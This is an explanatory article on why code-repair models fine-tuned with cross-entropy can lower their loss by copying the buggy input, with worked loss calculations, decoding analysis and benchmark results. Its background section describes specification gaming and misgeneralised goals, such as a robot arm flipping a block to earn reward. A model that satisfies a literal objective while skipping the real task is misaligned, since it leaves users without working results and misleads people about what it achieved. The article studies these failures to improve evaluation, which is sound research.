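# Copying instead of repairing: how a fine-tuning loss can fall without the task being learned, and what happens on other benchmarks

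## Background: training objectives, shortcuts and benchmarks

Automated program repair is the task of turning a buggy program into one that works. Many repair systems are language models, neural networks that write text or code in small pieces called tokens. Developers usually adapt such a model to repair by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Each example pairs a buggy program with the same program after someone fixed it, which serves as the reference answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the reference answers token by token.

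A fixed program is mostly identical to the buggy one, so a model can get nearly all of the answer right by repeating its input. If the model repeats the entire input (verbatim copying), it has repaired nothing. How much this should worry a developer depends partly on what the training objective measures and partly on how the developer tests the result.

### What the loss measures

Language models read and write tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). "Jumps" may be one token or two ("jump" and "s"), and in code a bracket or a run of spaces can be one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a list of perhaps 32,000 entries. It generates text by repeatedly picking a next token and appending it. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers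 inside the network, so that the token that came next in the training text becomes more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that fine-tuning uses the same procedure with different examples.

The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a buggy program $x$ and a reference repair $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, it is

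$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<i}$ for the reference tokens before position $i$. Training averages this over all the pairs. (Some papers, *Retracing the Past* (2025) among them, sum over the tokens without dividing by the length.) With natural logarithms, a correct token to which the model gave probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Lower is better, and zero would mean complete certainty about every correct token.

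The $y_{<i}$ in the formula means that during training the model always continues from the reference's text. A wrong guess early in the program therefore adds to the loss only at that token. In use, the model continues from its own output, so the same wrong guess can lead to errors in the rest of the program.

The loss also gives no partial credit. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the gradient of cross-entropy (the direction in which training moves the parameters) as if it came from a reward scheme in which the reference token gets a positive reward and every other token gets zero. The other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. A token that begins a different but equally good fix therefore gets the same zero reward as a syntax error.

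Cross-entropy is computed from the reference text and the model's probabilities, without compiling or running the program. It is therefore a task-blind objective, meaning a loss or reward with no term for whether the task was done. A model with zero loss would reproduce every reference repair, and those programs would work, but real models do not reach zero loss. Above zero, the loss cannot distinguish a missed token that leaves the bug in place from one in a comment.

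Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains on a score for whole answers. The model writes one or more complete answers, and some procedure gives each a number, the reward. The update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and, in many versions, low-scoring ones less probable. This requires no reference answer. For code, the obvious procedure is to run the program against tests. The objective then contains a term for the task, though a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without a proper repair. An RL reward can also ignore the task, for instance if it measures only the answer's length or layout.

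### Shortcuts and gamed specifications

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. In one example, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. In another example, BERT, an earlier language model from Google, could pick the right line of argument more often than chance by checking for the word "not". Its performance fell to chance once researchers removed such cues from the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026),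 a survey, still lists reliance on shortcut features as an important challenge for large language models.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could sort these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

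Specification gaming is a related failure with a different cause. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted. They compare it to a student who gets marks by copying a classmate's homework. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but such conditions are easy to forget. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because a weak one might never find the trick.

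The two problems need different fixes. In the stars and moons example, the objective is fine, since labelling every possible picture correctly would mean doing the task, but several rules fit the training data equally well. In the Lego example, the objective itself is wrong or incomplete, and more data of the same kind would not help because flipping the block earns the reward every time.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure caused by the training data alone. An agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned nothing but gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included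 stretches without monsters, fixed the problem without changing the reward. Usage of the term "shortcut learning" varies, however, and Geirhos and colleagues also apply it to exploited reward functions.

Verbatim copying has elements of both a flawed objective and a wrongly generalised one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that the two can occur together. In fine-tuning for repair, the objective is incomplete because cross-entropy has no term for whether the program works. The data also do little to separate "copy the input" from "copy the input but fix the bug", because both rules produce the same token almost everywhere. At the edit itself, the loss does favour the repair, by an amount that can be calculated.

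### Which rule a network ends up with

When several rules fit the training data equally well, other factors determine which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. On the standard test, all fifty were close to 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. If a misleading cue improves the score on the training kind of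 data, every copy should learn it and show the same defect, so differences between copies suggest that the training data did not determine which rule the models learned.

Trained networks also prefer simple features, so chance is only part of the explanation. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions, although one of the four reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs. On a synthetic dataset, networks relied on a simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and ignored more complex features that could predict all of them. The loss may be one reason. According to Geirhos and colleagues,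 cross-entropy in classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more quantitative account, in which the learner behaves like a program that compresses its training data. The total cost has two parts, the length of the rule and the length of whatever the rule fails to predict:

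$$\text{cost} = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{rule})$$

A learner that prefers short descriptions should adopt a complex rule only when the rule shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's own length. That reduction grows with the number of examples while the rule's length stays fixed, so learners should move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate. Networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed this path. None of this work on simplicity concerns code, but if the account carries over, we would expect a repair model to learn copying first. Copying is a very short rule, and a rule for finding bugs shortens the description of only the few tokens in each program that a repair changes.

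### Measuring repair

Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. A copy of the buggy input rightly scores zero, but so does a correct repair written differently from the reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is more lenient. It scores the overlap between an output and the reference in short token sequences, usually up to four tokens long, on a scale from 0 to 100.

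That leniency is a poor fit for repair. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) pairs wrong programs by users of a programming course with the correct versions that the same users submitted later. On average, the two versions differed by about eleven characters. A baseline that returned the wrong program unchanged scored 90.80 BLEU, with an exact match of 0% and no working programs. One of the paper's trained networks scored lower, at 88.67 BLEU, although it found a working repair for 62.58% of the programs when given a hundred attempts at each.

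A BLEU score for edited code therefore means little without the score from copying the input unchanged. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of coding benchmarks, reports this copying baseline for its repair task and ranks repair models by exact match. However, *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a review of research on models that revise code, found no such baseline in any of the articles it covered.

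The alternative is to run the program. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved, as judged by tests, with one attempt each; for repair, a "problem" is one buggy program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate the general version, pass@k, by drawing $n$ answers per problem, counting the $c$ answers that pass, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

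The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For $k=1$ the expression in the brackets reduces to $c/n$. Chen and colleagues also found that the BLEU scores of working and failing programs overlapped considerably, so a rise in BLEU need not mean more working programs.

Pass@1 can count incorrect code as correct if the tests miss its errors. HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added about eighty times as many, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Pass@1 also does not measure over-editing, which means changing more code than the repair needs. A complete rewrite that passes the tests counts as a full success, so Shirafuji and colleagues also report the number of changed characters.

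Test results also depend on where the test programs come from, whatever the metric. Developers commonly split one collection at random into a training part and a test part. The test is then in-domain, meaning that its programs are of the same kind as the training data, and any regularity that a shortcut exploits is present in both parts. Redundant code, which repeats other code, adds another problem because a model can answer from memory when a test program also occurs in the training part. Shirafuji and colleagues removed duplicate pairs before splitting for this reason. An out-of-domain test uses data of a different kind, often a second benchmark that other people built from other sources. The regularity may be missing there, in which case a model that relied on it loses its advantage, while a model that learned the task should keep most of its own. Cross-benchmark generalisation means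 that a gain on the benchmark a model was trained for also appears on others.

Models that score almost the same on one benchmark can differ widely on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the benchmark that matched the training data. In that data, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other, so word overlap is a useful cue. A second benchmark, HANS, includes pairs that share words but where one sentence doesn't follow from the other, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps of this kind ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with another hundred copies and found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between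 scores on the two benchmarks.

A low score on a second benchmark does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. The new problems may be harder, fine-tuning may have damaged a skill the model had before (forgetting), or the new test may not accept the format of the model's answers. A good score does not rule out a shortcut either, since two benchmarks can share the same misleading cue. The wrong answers themselves can help separate incoherent failure from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, a distinction Shah and colleagues draw in their work on misgeneralised goals. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they paired it with a guide that took the wrong route, it skilfully followed the guide past every obstacle and lost points all the way. Garbled code from a repair model resembles the first failure, while a flawless copy of the buggy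 program is much closer to the second.

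## Why copying gives a low loss

*Syntax Is Not Enough* (Samant, 2025) shows a pair from CodeXGLUE's repair data, in which placeholders replace the original names. The buggy line is `int VAR_5 = VAR_1.METHOD_2(VAR_4);`, and the fixed line has `VAR_2` instead of `VAR_1`. A model that copies the buggy line gets everything right except one name.

### Splitting the loss

The tokens of a reference answer fall into two groups. A repeated token is the one that comes next if the model simply carries on copying its input. All other tokens are changed tokens. (After a deletion, the first token counts as changed, because the answer skips ahead in the input.) If $c$ is the share of changed tokens, the average loss is

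$$L = (1-c)\,L_{\text{repeated}} + c\,L_{\text{changed}}$$

where each term on the right contains the average loss within its group.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, 3 of them changed from the input. A "copier" and a "repairer" both give probability 0.99 to each repeated token, but the copier gives 0.01 to each changed token and the repairer gives 0.5. A baseline model spreads its probability evenly over the 32,100 tokens in the vocabulary of CodeT5-small, the code model that Samant fine-tuned.

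| | From the 97 repeated tokens | From the 3 changed tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.07 | 0.31 | 10.38 |
| Copier | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.148 |
| Repairer | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

The copier has earned about 98.9% of the repairer's reduction in loss without fixing anything.

Measuring from uniform guessing exaggerates how far the loss falls, since a model already trained on some code starts much lower. Samant's training loss began at 2.095, and measured from there, the copier in the illustration still achieves about 94% of the reduction. Samant's loss ended at 0.126 on the training data and 0.076 on held-out data. A loss this low is possible even if the model predicts the changed tokens poorly. If 3% of the tokens were changed and the model assigned a probability of 0.99 to each of the others, a loss of 0.076 would leave a probability of only about 0.11 for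 each changed token.

The result depends heavily on $c$. *Patching as Translation* (Ding, Ray and colleagues, 2020) studied one-line Java fixes, in which roughly 80% of the tokens are copies. With $c = 0.2$ and the same probabilities as before, the copier's loss rises to 0.93 and the repairer's to 0.15. A low average loss is therefore least informative when the programs are long and the fixes are short.

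### Correct tokens in view

Teacher forcing means having the model continue from the reference text during training. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) still describes it as the implicit standard for language models that use the transformer, the usual network design.

Teacher forcing limits how much a missed edit adds to the loss, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. If it gives almost no probability to `VAR_2` in the example above, the loss is high only at that token, since `.METHOD_2(VAR_4);` is plain copying again. The same applies to longer edits. If the fix inserts a check for a missing value, the hard part is predicting that the check starts there. Given its first tokens, the rest are much easier to predict, so only one or two of the changed tokens may add much to the loss.

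*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which a model can predict most of the answer by copying, without learning to solve the task. The input lists the edges of a graph in which several paths lead away from a central node, and names one end point as the goal. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. During training it sees the correct previous nodes, so it can predict nearly every node by finding the edge that begins with the previous node and copying the other end. Only the first step away from the centre requires knowing which path reaches the goal. Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed on new graphs of the same kind, although reading the path backwards from the goal would have solved the task.

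*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the failure in two stages. The model first learns the lookup rule for the later nodes. Those nodes then stop providing any training signal about the plan, so the model has to learn the first step in isolation, and it memorises the training answers instead. On new graphs it picks a first step at random and follows that path without error. Bachmann and Nagarajan avoided the problem in some settings by hiding the reference and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

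Repair is a different task, and the evidence for the right edit is often nearby. But in both tasks, one token determines the answer while the loss averages over all tokens.

When the model generates a repair and has written `VAR_1`, its output matches the buggy input exactly, and the obvious continuation is more of the input. Training on reference repairs gives it little practice at recovering from this, because the text before each prediction always contains the fix. Some exposure to its own predictions during training may help. Fahes and colleagues did not test code repair, but when they blended a small model's predictions into the reference tokens it read during training, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 49.3%.

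### Copying comes early

Language models also learn to copy from their context early in their general training, before fine-tuning. Transformers use components called attention heads to draw on earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type called an induction head. When the current token is A, the head finds the token B that followed an earlier A and makes B more probable as the next token. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token information about the one before it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the continuation "sat on the mat" more probable.

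A repair model's input contains many such earlier occurrences. After `int VAR_5 =`, an induction head would promote `VAR_1`, the buggy token from the input. The model can fix the bug only if what it has learned about repair outweighs the induction head's effect at that token.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these heads formed abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) dates them to about step 1,000 of 143,000 in Pythia, a family of open models. The timing hardly depends on model size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) predicts it from just the length of the training texts and the number processed at once. Whether the heads form at all depends on how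 often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. They should form readily in models trained on source code, where names and phrases constantly recur, though Aoyama and colleagues worked with ordinary and artificial language.

Studies disagree somewhat about when copying becomes reliable. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that its models could copy robustly from context only after about 38,000 updates, long after the training loss had stopped falling quickly. Olsson and colleagues have causal evidence linking induction heads to behaviour in small attention-only networks, but mostly correlational evidence in large models.

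The best evidence for repair itself is the training curve from Ding and colleagues, who trained a standard transformer on about 55,000 one-line fixes. In the first ten passes through the data, the model's accuracy at predicting each token from the preceding reference tokens climbed steeply to about 83%, but it got only 4.5% of complete repairs right. Token accuracy then rose slowly to about 85%, while the share of correct complete repairs nearly tripled. Ding and colleagues describe the first phase as simple copying, in which the model became very confident about the repeated tokens and gave very low probabilities to the changed ones.

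### Copying does not minimise the loss

The second phase suggests that copying is not the best a model can do on this objective. Samant is right that copying is a low-loss strategy, but calling loss and repair success "orthogonal" is too strong, because token accuracy and complete repairs had a rank correlation of 0.914 over the course of Ding and colleagues' training.

For each token, the cross-entropy gradient on the correct choice's score has a size of one minus that choice's current probability. Near the start of training, this is close to 1 for every token, so the repeated tokens in the 100-token example supply about 97% of the total. Once the model has become the copier, the size is 0.01 for each repeated token and 0.99 for each changed one, so the three changed tokens supply about three quarters of the total. They are still harder to learn from, because copying follows the same rule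 in every program, while the edits in different programs require different rules.

There is also an exact statement of what the loss favours. Let $q$ be the true distribution of reference answers for a given buggy program and $p$ the model's distribution. The expected loss, summed over the tokens of the answer, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, measures how unpredictable the answers are, and the model cannot change it. The second measures how far $p$ is from $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Putting nearly all the probability on a copy is therefore optimal only if nearly all the references are copies. For a single token, a high probability of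 copying is optimal when nothing in the input indicates an edit. If the reference keeps a token in 97 of 100 cases that the model cannot distinguish, the best probability for copying it is 0.97.

How often the edit is predictable depends on the task. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point out in *MAP's not dead yet* that "Hello wrold." has practically one correction. Bugs can be far more ambiguous. In Ding and colleagues' data, 89.5% of the fixes contained a token that was not in the buggy line, and 49.5% contained one that was nowhere else in the file. Even identical bugs were often fixed differently. In about half of 173 pairings of a test bug with an identical line in the training data, the two fixes had a BLEU score below 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1). For instance, `LOG.error(e);` became `LOG.warn(e);` in one project and got a longer error message in another.

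So part of the problem is missing information, which changing the loss would not supply. Giving the model more code may not supply it either. When Ding and colleagues added up to 500 tokens of surrounding code, the share of correct repairs on test data without duplicates fell from 3.30% to 1.83%, and they could not say why.

### The likeliest answer can be a copy

Even a model with exactly the right distribution may return the buggy program, because greedy decoding and beam search both look for the single most likely output. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial answers, five in Samant's case, and returns the complete answer with the highest score.

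Samant estimates that 5–8% of the CodeXGLUE pairs show no meaningful difference. Suppose, then, that 6% of the training pairs contain no change, and that for a given buggy program the other 94% of the probability is spread evenly over 60 possible edits. Each edit then has a probability of about 1.57%. A perfectly fitted model assigns a 94% probability to some change, yet the unchanged program is nearly four times as likely as any particular edit. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is unchanged, the unchanged program is the most likely single output whenever there are more than $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ equally likely edits, which at 6% means sixteen or more.

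Greedy decoding produces this copy if the edits begin at different places. At each place, the probability for the next input token includes the 6% for the unchanged program plus the probability of every edit that begins later. Even at the last possible place, copying has 6%, compared with at most 1.57% for an edit. If several edits begin with the same token at the same place, their probabilities add up, and greedy decoding may follow them instead. Beam search ranks the copied text first at every step and returns it. If the test data had the same flaw, exact match would not reveal the problem, because the copy would score 6% and the best single edit 1.57%.

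Random sampling, by contrast, draws each answer with the probability the model assigns to it, so it returns the copy only 6% of the time. If only one of the 60 edits is right, a single sample has a 1.57% chance of being that edit. A hundred samples have about a 79% chance of including it, and tests could then identify it.

However, sampling can introduce errors even when each correct token is very likely. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to each of 97 repeated tokens gets all of them right in only 38% of samples. Yoshida and colleagues describe the same trade-off using stories in which one word in ten is misspelled. Almost every sample contains errors, even though the most likely version of the story has none.

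The copying problem occurs in machine translation. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that 1.1–2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets had a "translation" that mostly copied the source sentence. On the English–French set, 2.6% of outputs were copies with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of twenty. When they turned 10% of the pairs in a cleaner dataset into copies, BLEU more than halved for every setting except greedy decoding.

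Greedy decoding did better than a wide beam in translation because a copy and a translation usually begin with different words. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying. A wide beam can keep the unlikely beginning long enough for the likely words that follow to make up for it. Greedy decoding doesn't avoid copying in repair, because the correct answer normally begins exactly like the copy. The unlikely step there is the first change to the input, so greedy decoding doesn't make it.

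A remedy for copying in machine translation may not work for program repair either. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested a method that draws many samples and returns the one most similar to the rest. When about 10% of the training data were copies, beam search returned copies around half the time, while this method did so less than 10% of the time. The method can avoid a copied source sentence because it looks nothing like the sampled translations. But a copied program differs from each candidate repair in one place, while two different repairs usually differ from each other in two, so the method would probably select the copy.

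### Asking for a diff

Some copying is unavoidable if the answer has to be a whole program. A developer can reduce the share of copied tokens in the loss by asking for a diff, which describes only the changes. In the common search-and-replace format, the model quotes the code to find and then writes its replacement. If the three changed tokens sit in a ten-token line, the answer shrinks from 100 tokens to about 20, and their share rises from 3% to 15%. With the same probabilities as before, the copier's loss would be 0.70 instead of 0.148. The actual loss would be higher, because the model also has to choose which line to quote, which takes more than copying. Another option is to keep the whole program and weight its tokens differently. *PAFT* (2026) does this after marking the tokens that the model could copy.

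Writing the answer as a diff does not change which answer is most likely. In the example with 60 edits, an empty diff still has a probability of 6% and each edit 1.57%, so a thorough search would still return "no change". But the first step of decoding now determines whether there is any edit. Beginning an edit has a probability of 94% and stopping has 6%, so greedy decoding begins an edit.

Ding and colleagues tried a version of this with a second model, which pointed to the start and end of the faulty stretch and wrote only the new tokens. It repaired 4.31% of the test bugs with its first answer, compared with 3.30% for the model that rewrote the line, and its token accuracy and rate of complete repairs rose more closely together. With 25 attempts per bug, it did slightly worse, at 7.83% compared with 8.20%, apparently because it chose one location too early.

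In *Copy That!*, Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020) kept the whole program as output but let the model copy a long stretch of the input in one step. On short Java methods, its accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 14.8% for a model that copied token by token. The unchanged input also ranked lower among the model's candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if it always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, fell from 0.74 to 0.28.

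The advantage also appears in newer models that fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) tested such models on an editing benchmark, where search-and-replace solved 23.3% of the problems and complete rewrites solved 11.4%. Editing single tokens solved only 5.2%, but this rose to 30.0% when the models were given the correct positions. Finding the place to edit was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

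Diffs also introduce errors. Search-and-replace fails if the quoted code occurs more than once in the file. This caused all 11 search-and-replace failures in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), even though the edits were correct. The unified diff, the standard format of version-control tools, avoids this problem by using line numbers, but *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) rejected it as unnatural for models that have mostly read ordinary code. The unified diff also surrounds each change with unchanged lines, and *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) attributes a marked drop in accuracy to them. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) compared several formats across models and found that search-and-replace worked well for most of the stronger models and very poorly for some of the weaker ones.

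## Repair models that return the buggy code unchanged

In *CoditT5*, Zhang, Panthaplackel and colleagues (2022) counted how often fine-tuned models return their input unchanged. They fine-tuned PLBART and CodeT5, two models pretrained on code, separately on three editing tasks. In bug fixing, the model rewrites a buggy Java method. In code review, it revises a Java method in response to a reviewer's comment. In comment updating, it corrects a comment to match code that has changed.

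The table gives the share of test answers that were plain copies. CoditT5 is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Test set | Examples | PLBART | CodeT5 | CoditT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, short methods | 5,831 | 6.48% | 7.97% | 0.55% |
| Bug fixing, longer methods | 6,538 | 10.92% | 10.08% | 0.78% |
| Comment updating, hand-checked subset | 150 | 21.33% | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Comment updating, full set | 1,971 | 34.25% | 25.47% | 5.73% |
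| Code review | 1,718 | 22.24% | 29.28% | 1.28% |

The code review figures are surprising because the input in that task describes the change. In one example, the reviewer preferred a qualified name to a static import, so `emptyList()` should have become `Collections.emptyList()`, but PLBART returned the method unchanged. The models also made the opposite mistake of changing too much. When a reviewer pointed out that a check should have used `capacityFactor` instead of `numSegments`, CodeT5 deleted the whole check.

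The share of changed tokens does not explain why the models copied comments more often than buggy methods. In the fine-tuning data, a code edit covers about 12 tokens on average and a comment edit about 4. Code snippets in the general training data for CoditT5 average 102 tokens and comments 15. If lengths in the fine-tuning data are similar, an edit changes roughly 12% of a code snippet and 27% of a comment, so copying should lead to a higher loss for comments than for code.

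One possible reason is that comment updating and code review had only 16,494 and 13,753 training pairs, about a third as many as either bug-fixing set. This would fit the account by Marty and colleagues, in which a learner adopts a complex rule only once it has enough examples to justify it. The right edit may also be harder to predict in these tasks, which would make a copy more likely to be the top answer. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

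### Writing an edit plan first

CoditT5 has the same design as CodeT5-base, with 223 million parameters, and starts from that model's parameters. It first writes an edit plan listing the insertions, deletions and replacements to make, then writes the new program. Only the program counts as the answer. The plan is not enough on its own because, for example, an instruction to insert a word does not specify where it goes.

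To teach the model this format, Zhang and colleagues damaged 5.9 million code snippets and 1.6 million comments by masking, deleting or inserting pieces. They matched the size and mix of the damage to the edits in the fine-tuning data. The model learned to write a plan for undoing the damage, then the restored text. They then fine-tuned it on the three tasks in the same format.

As with a diff, the model has to start by stating an edit, but the program it then writes may not follow this plan. On short buggy methods, 92% of the programs were consistent with the plan, but in code review only 74% were. In some of the inconsistent cases, the model wrote a faulty plan and then a correct program.

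The plans nearly eliminated copying but raised accuracy much less. The next table compares CodeT5 with CoditT5. (The paper gives no BLEU scores for bug fixing.)

| Test set | Fall in copies (points) | Exact match, CodeT5 | Exact match, CoditT5 | BLEU, CodeT5 | BLEU, CoditT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, short methods | 7.42 | 34.81% | 37.52% | | |
| Bug fixing, longer methods | 9.30 | 26.66% | 29.96% | | |
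| Comment updating, hand-checked subset | 14.00 | 38.00% | 43.33% | 65.20 | 64.56 |
| Comment updating, full set | 19.74 | 28.56% | 29.38% | 58.37 | 55.30 |
| Code review | 28.00 | 34.98% | 37.19% | 83.20 | 80.50 |

In code review, CoditT5's copy rate was 28 points lower than CodeT5's, but its exact-match rate was only 2.2 points higher. Its share of answers that changed the code without matching the reference must therefore have been about 26 points higher. Some of those answers may be acceptable alternatives, but CodeT5 seems to have copied mostly when it could not produce the right edit, and CoditT5 often could not produce it either. The result is mixed for developers, because a program can detect an unchanged answer, but someone has to read a wrong edit to reject it.

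Most of the gain in bug fixing came from the edit-plan format. As a control, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary CodeT5 to write edit plans, without CoditT5's training on damaged code. It reached 36.37% on short methods and 29.28% on longer ones, and its gap to CoditT5 was not statistically significant on the longer methods. They give no copy rate for this control, so it is unclear how much the format alone reduces copying. They also warn that the general training data, which come from open-source projects, may contain examples similar to the test data.

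A reranking experiment suggests that CodeT5 often generated the right answer but didn't rank it first. Zhang and colleagues reranked CodeT5's twenty best candidates for each input, adding CoditT5's score for each candidate and its edits. Exact match in code review rose from 34.98% to 43.42%, so for at least 8% of the methods the right answer was already on CodeT5's list, below another candidate. In a comment-updating example, the code had switched from radians to degrees. CodeT5's top candidate copied the old comment, while the reranked answer added "in degrees".

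*Using Transfer Learning for Code-Related Tasks* (2022) reports a similar pattern. It tested T5, the general-purpose model that CodeT5's design is based on, on longer methods from the same original collection of bug fixes. A version trained on several tasks at once repaired 3.65% of them with one attempt and 19.17% with five. *Studying the Usage of Text-To-Text Transfer Transformer to Support Code-Related Tasks* (2021) likewise found that T5 did about as well as an older system with one attempt and better with more. Accuracy would rise this way if the model's first attempt were often a copy of the buggy code, but also if it were often a plausible wrong edit.

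### Scores that hide copying

CodeXGLUE's repair task draws on that collection too. The collection pairs Java methods before and after public GitHub changes from 2011 to 2017 whose messages combined a word such as "fix" with one such as "bug". It uses placeholders for the names of variables and custom methods, excludes pairs in which either version had a syntax error, and separates short methods of up to 50 tokens from longer ones of 51 to 100.

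The first row below is the benchmark's copying baseline. The others are an LSTM (an older type of network), a transformer with no general training on code, and CodeBERT, which had that training.

| | BLEU, short | Exact match, short | BLEU, longer | Exact match, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 78.06 | 0.0% | 90.91 | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
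| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On short methods, every trained model has a lower BLEU score than a baseline that returns the buggy code unchanged. On longer methods, only CodeBERT beats that baseline, by 0.16 points.

Saberi and Fard (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Syntactical Information for Pre-Trained Programming Language Models*, list later results on the short methods. Their own model, CodeBERTER, had the highest BLEU score, 78.2, only 0.14 above the score for copying, and repaired 17.8% of the methods. NSEdit, which predicts where to edit, repaired the most, 24.04%, but had the lowest BLEU score in the list, 71.06. Saberi and Fard warn that BLEU or exact match can mislead on its own, and they aim to raise both. NSEdit's results suggest that BLEU is a poor goal for this task even alongside exact match. *RAP-Gen* (2023) considers the same copying baseline and concludes that exact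 match should be the primary measure.

CodeBLEU, a more code-specific similarity score, has the same weakness, although it also compares the syntax trees and data flow of two programs. *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022) trained T5 to revise Java methods as a reviewer would want. The model's median CodeBLEU was above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but without a reviewer's comment as input, only about 5% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The paper warns that a model that changed nothing would probably also score high.

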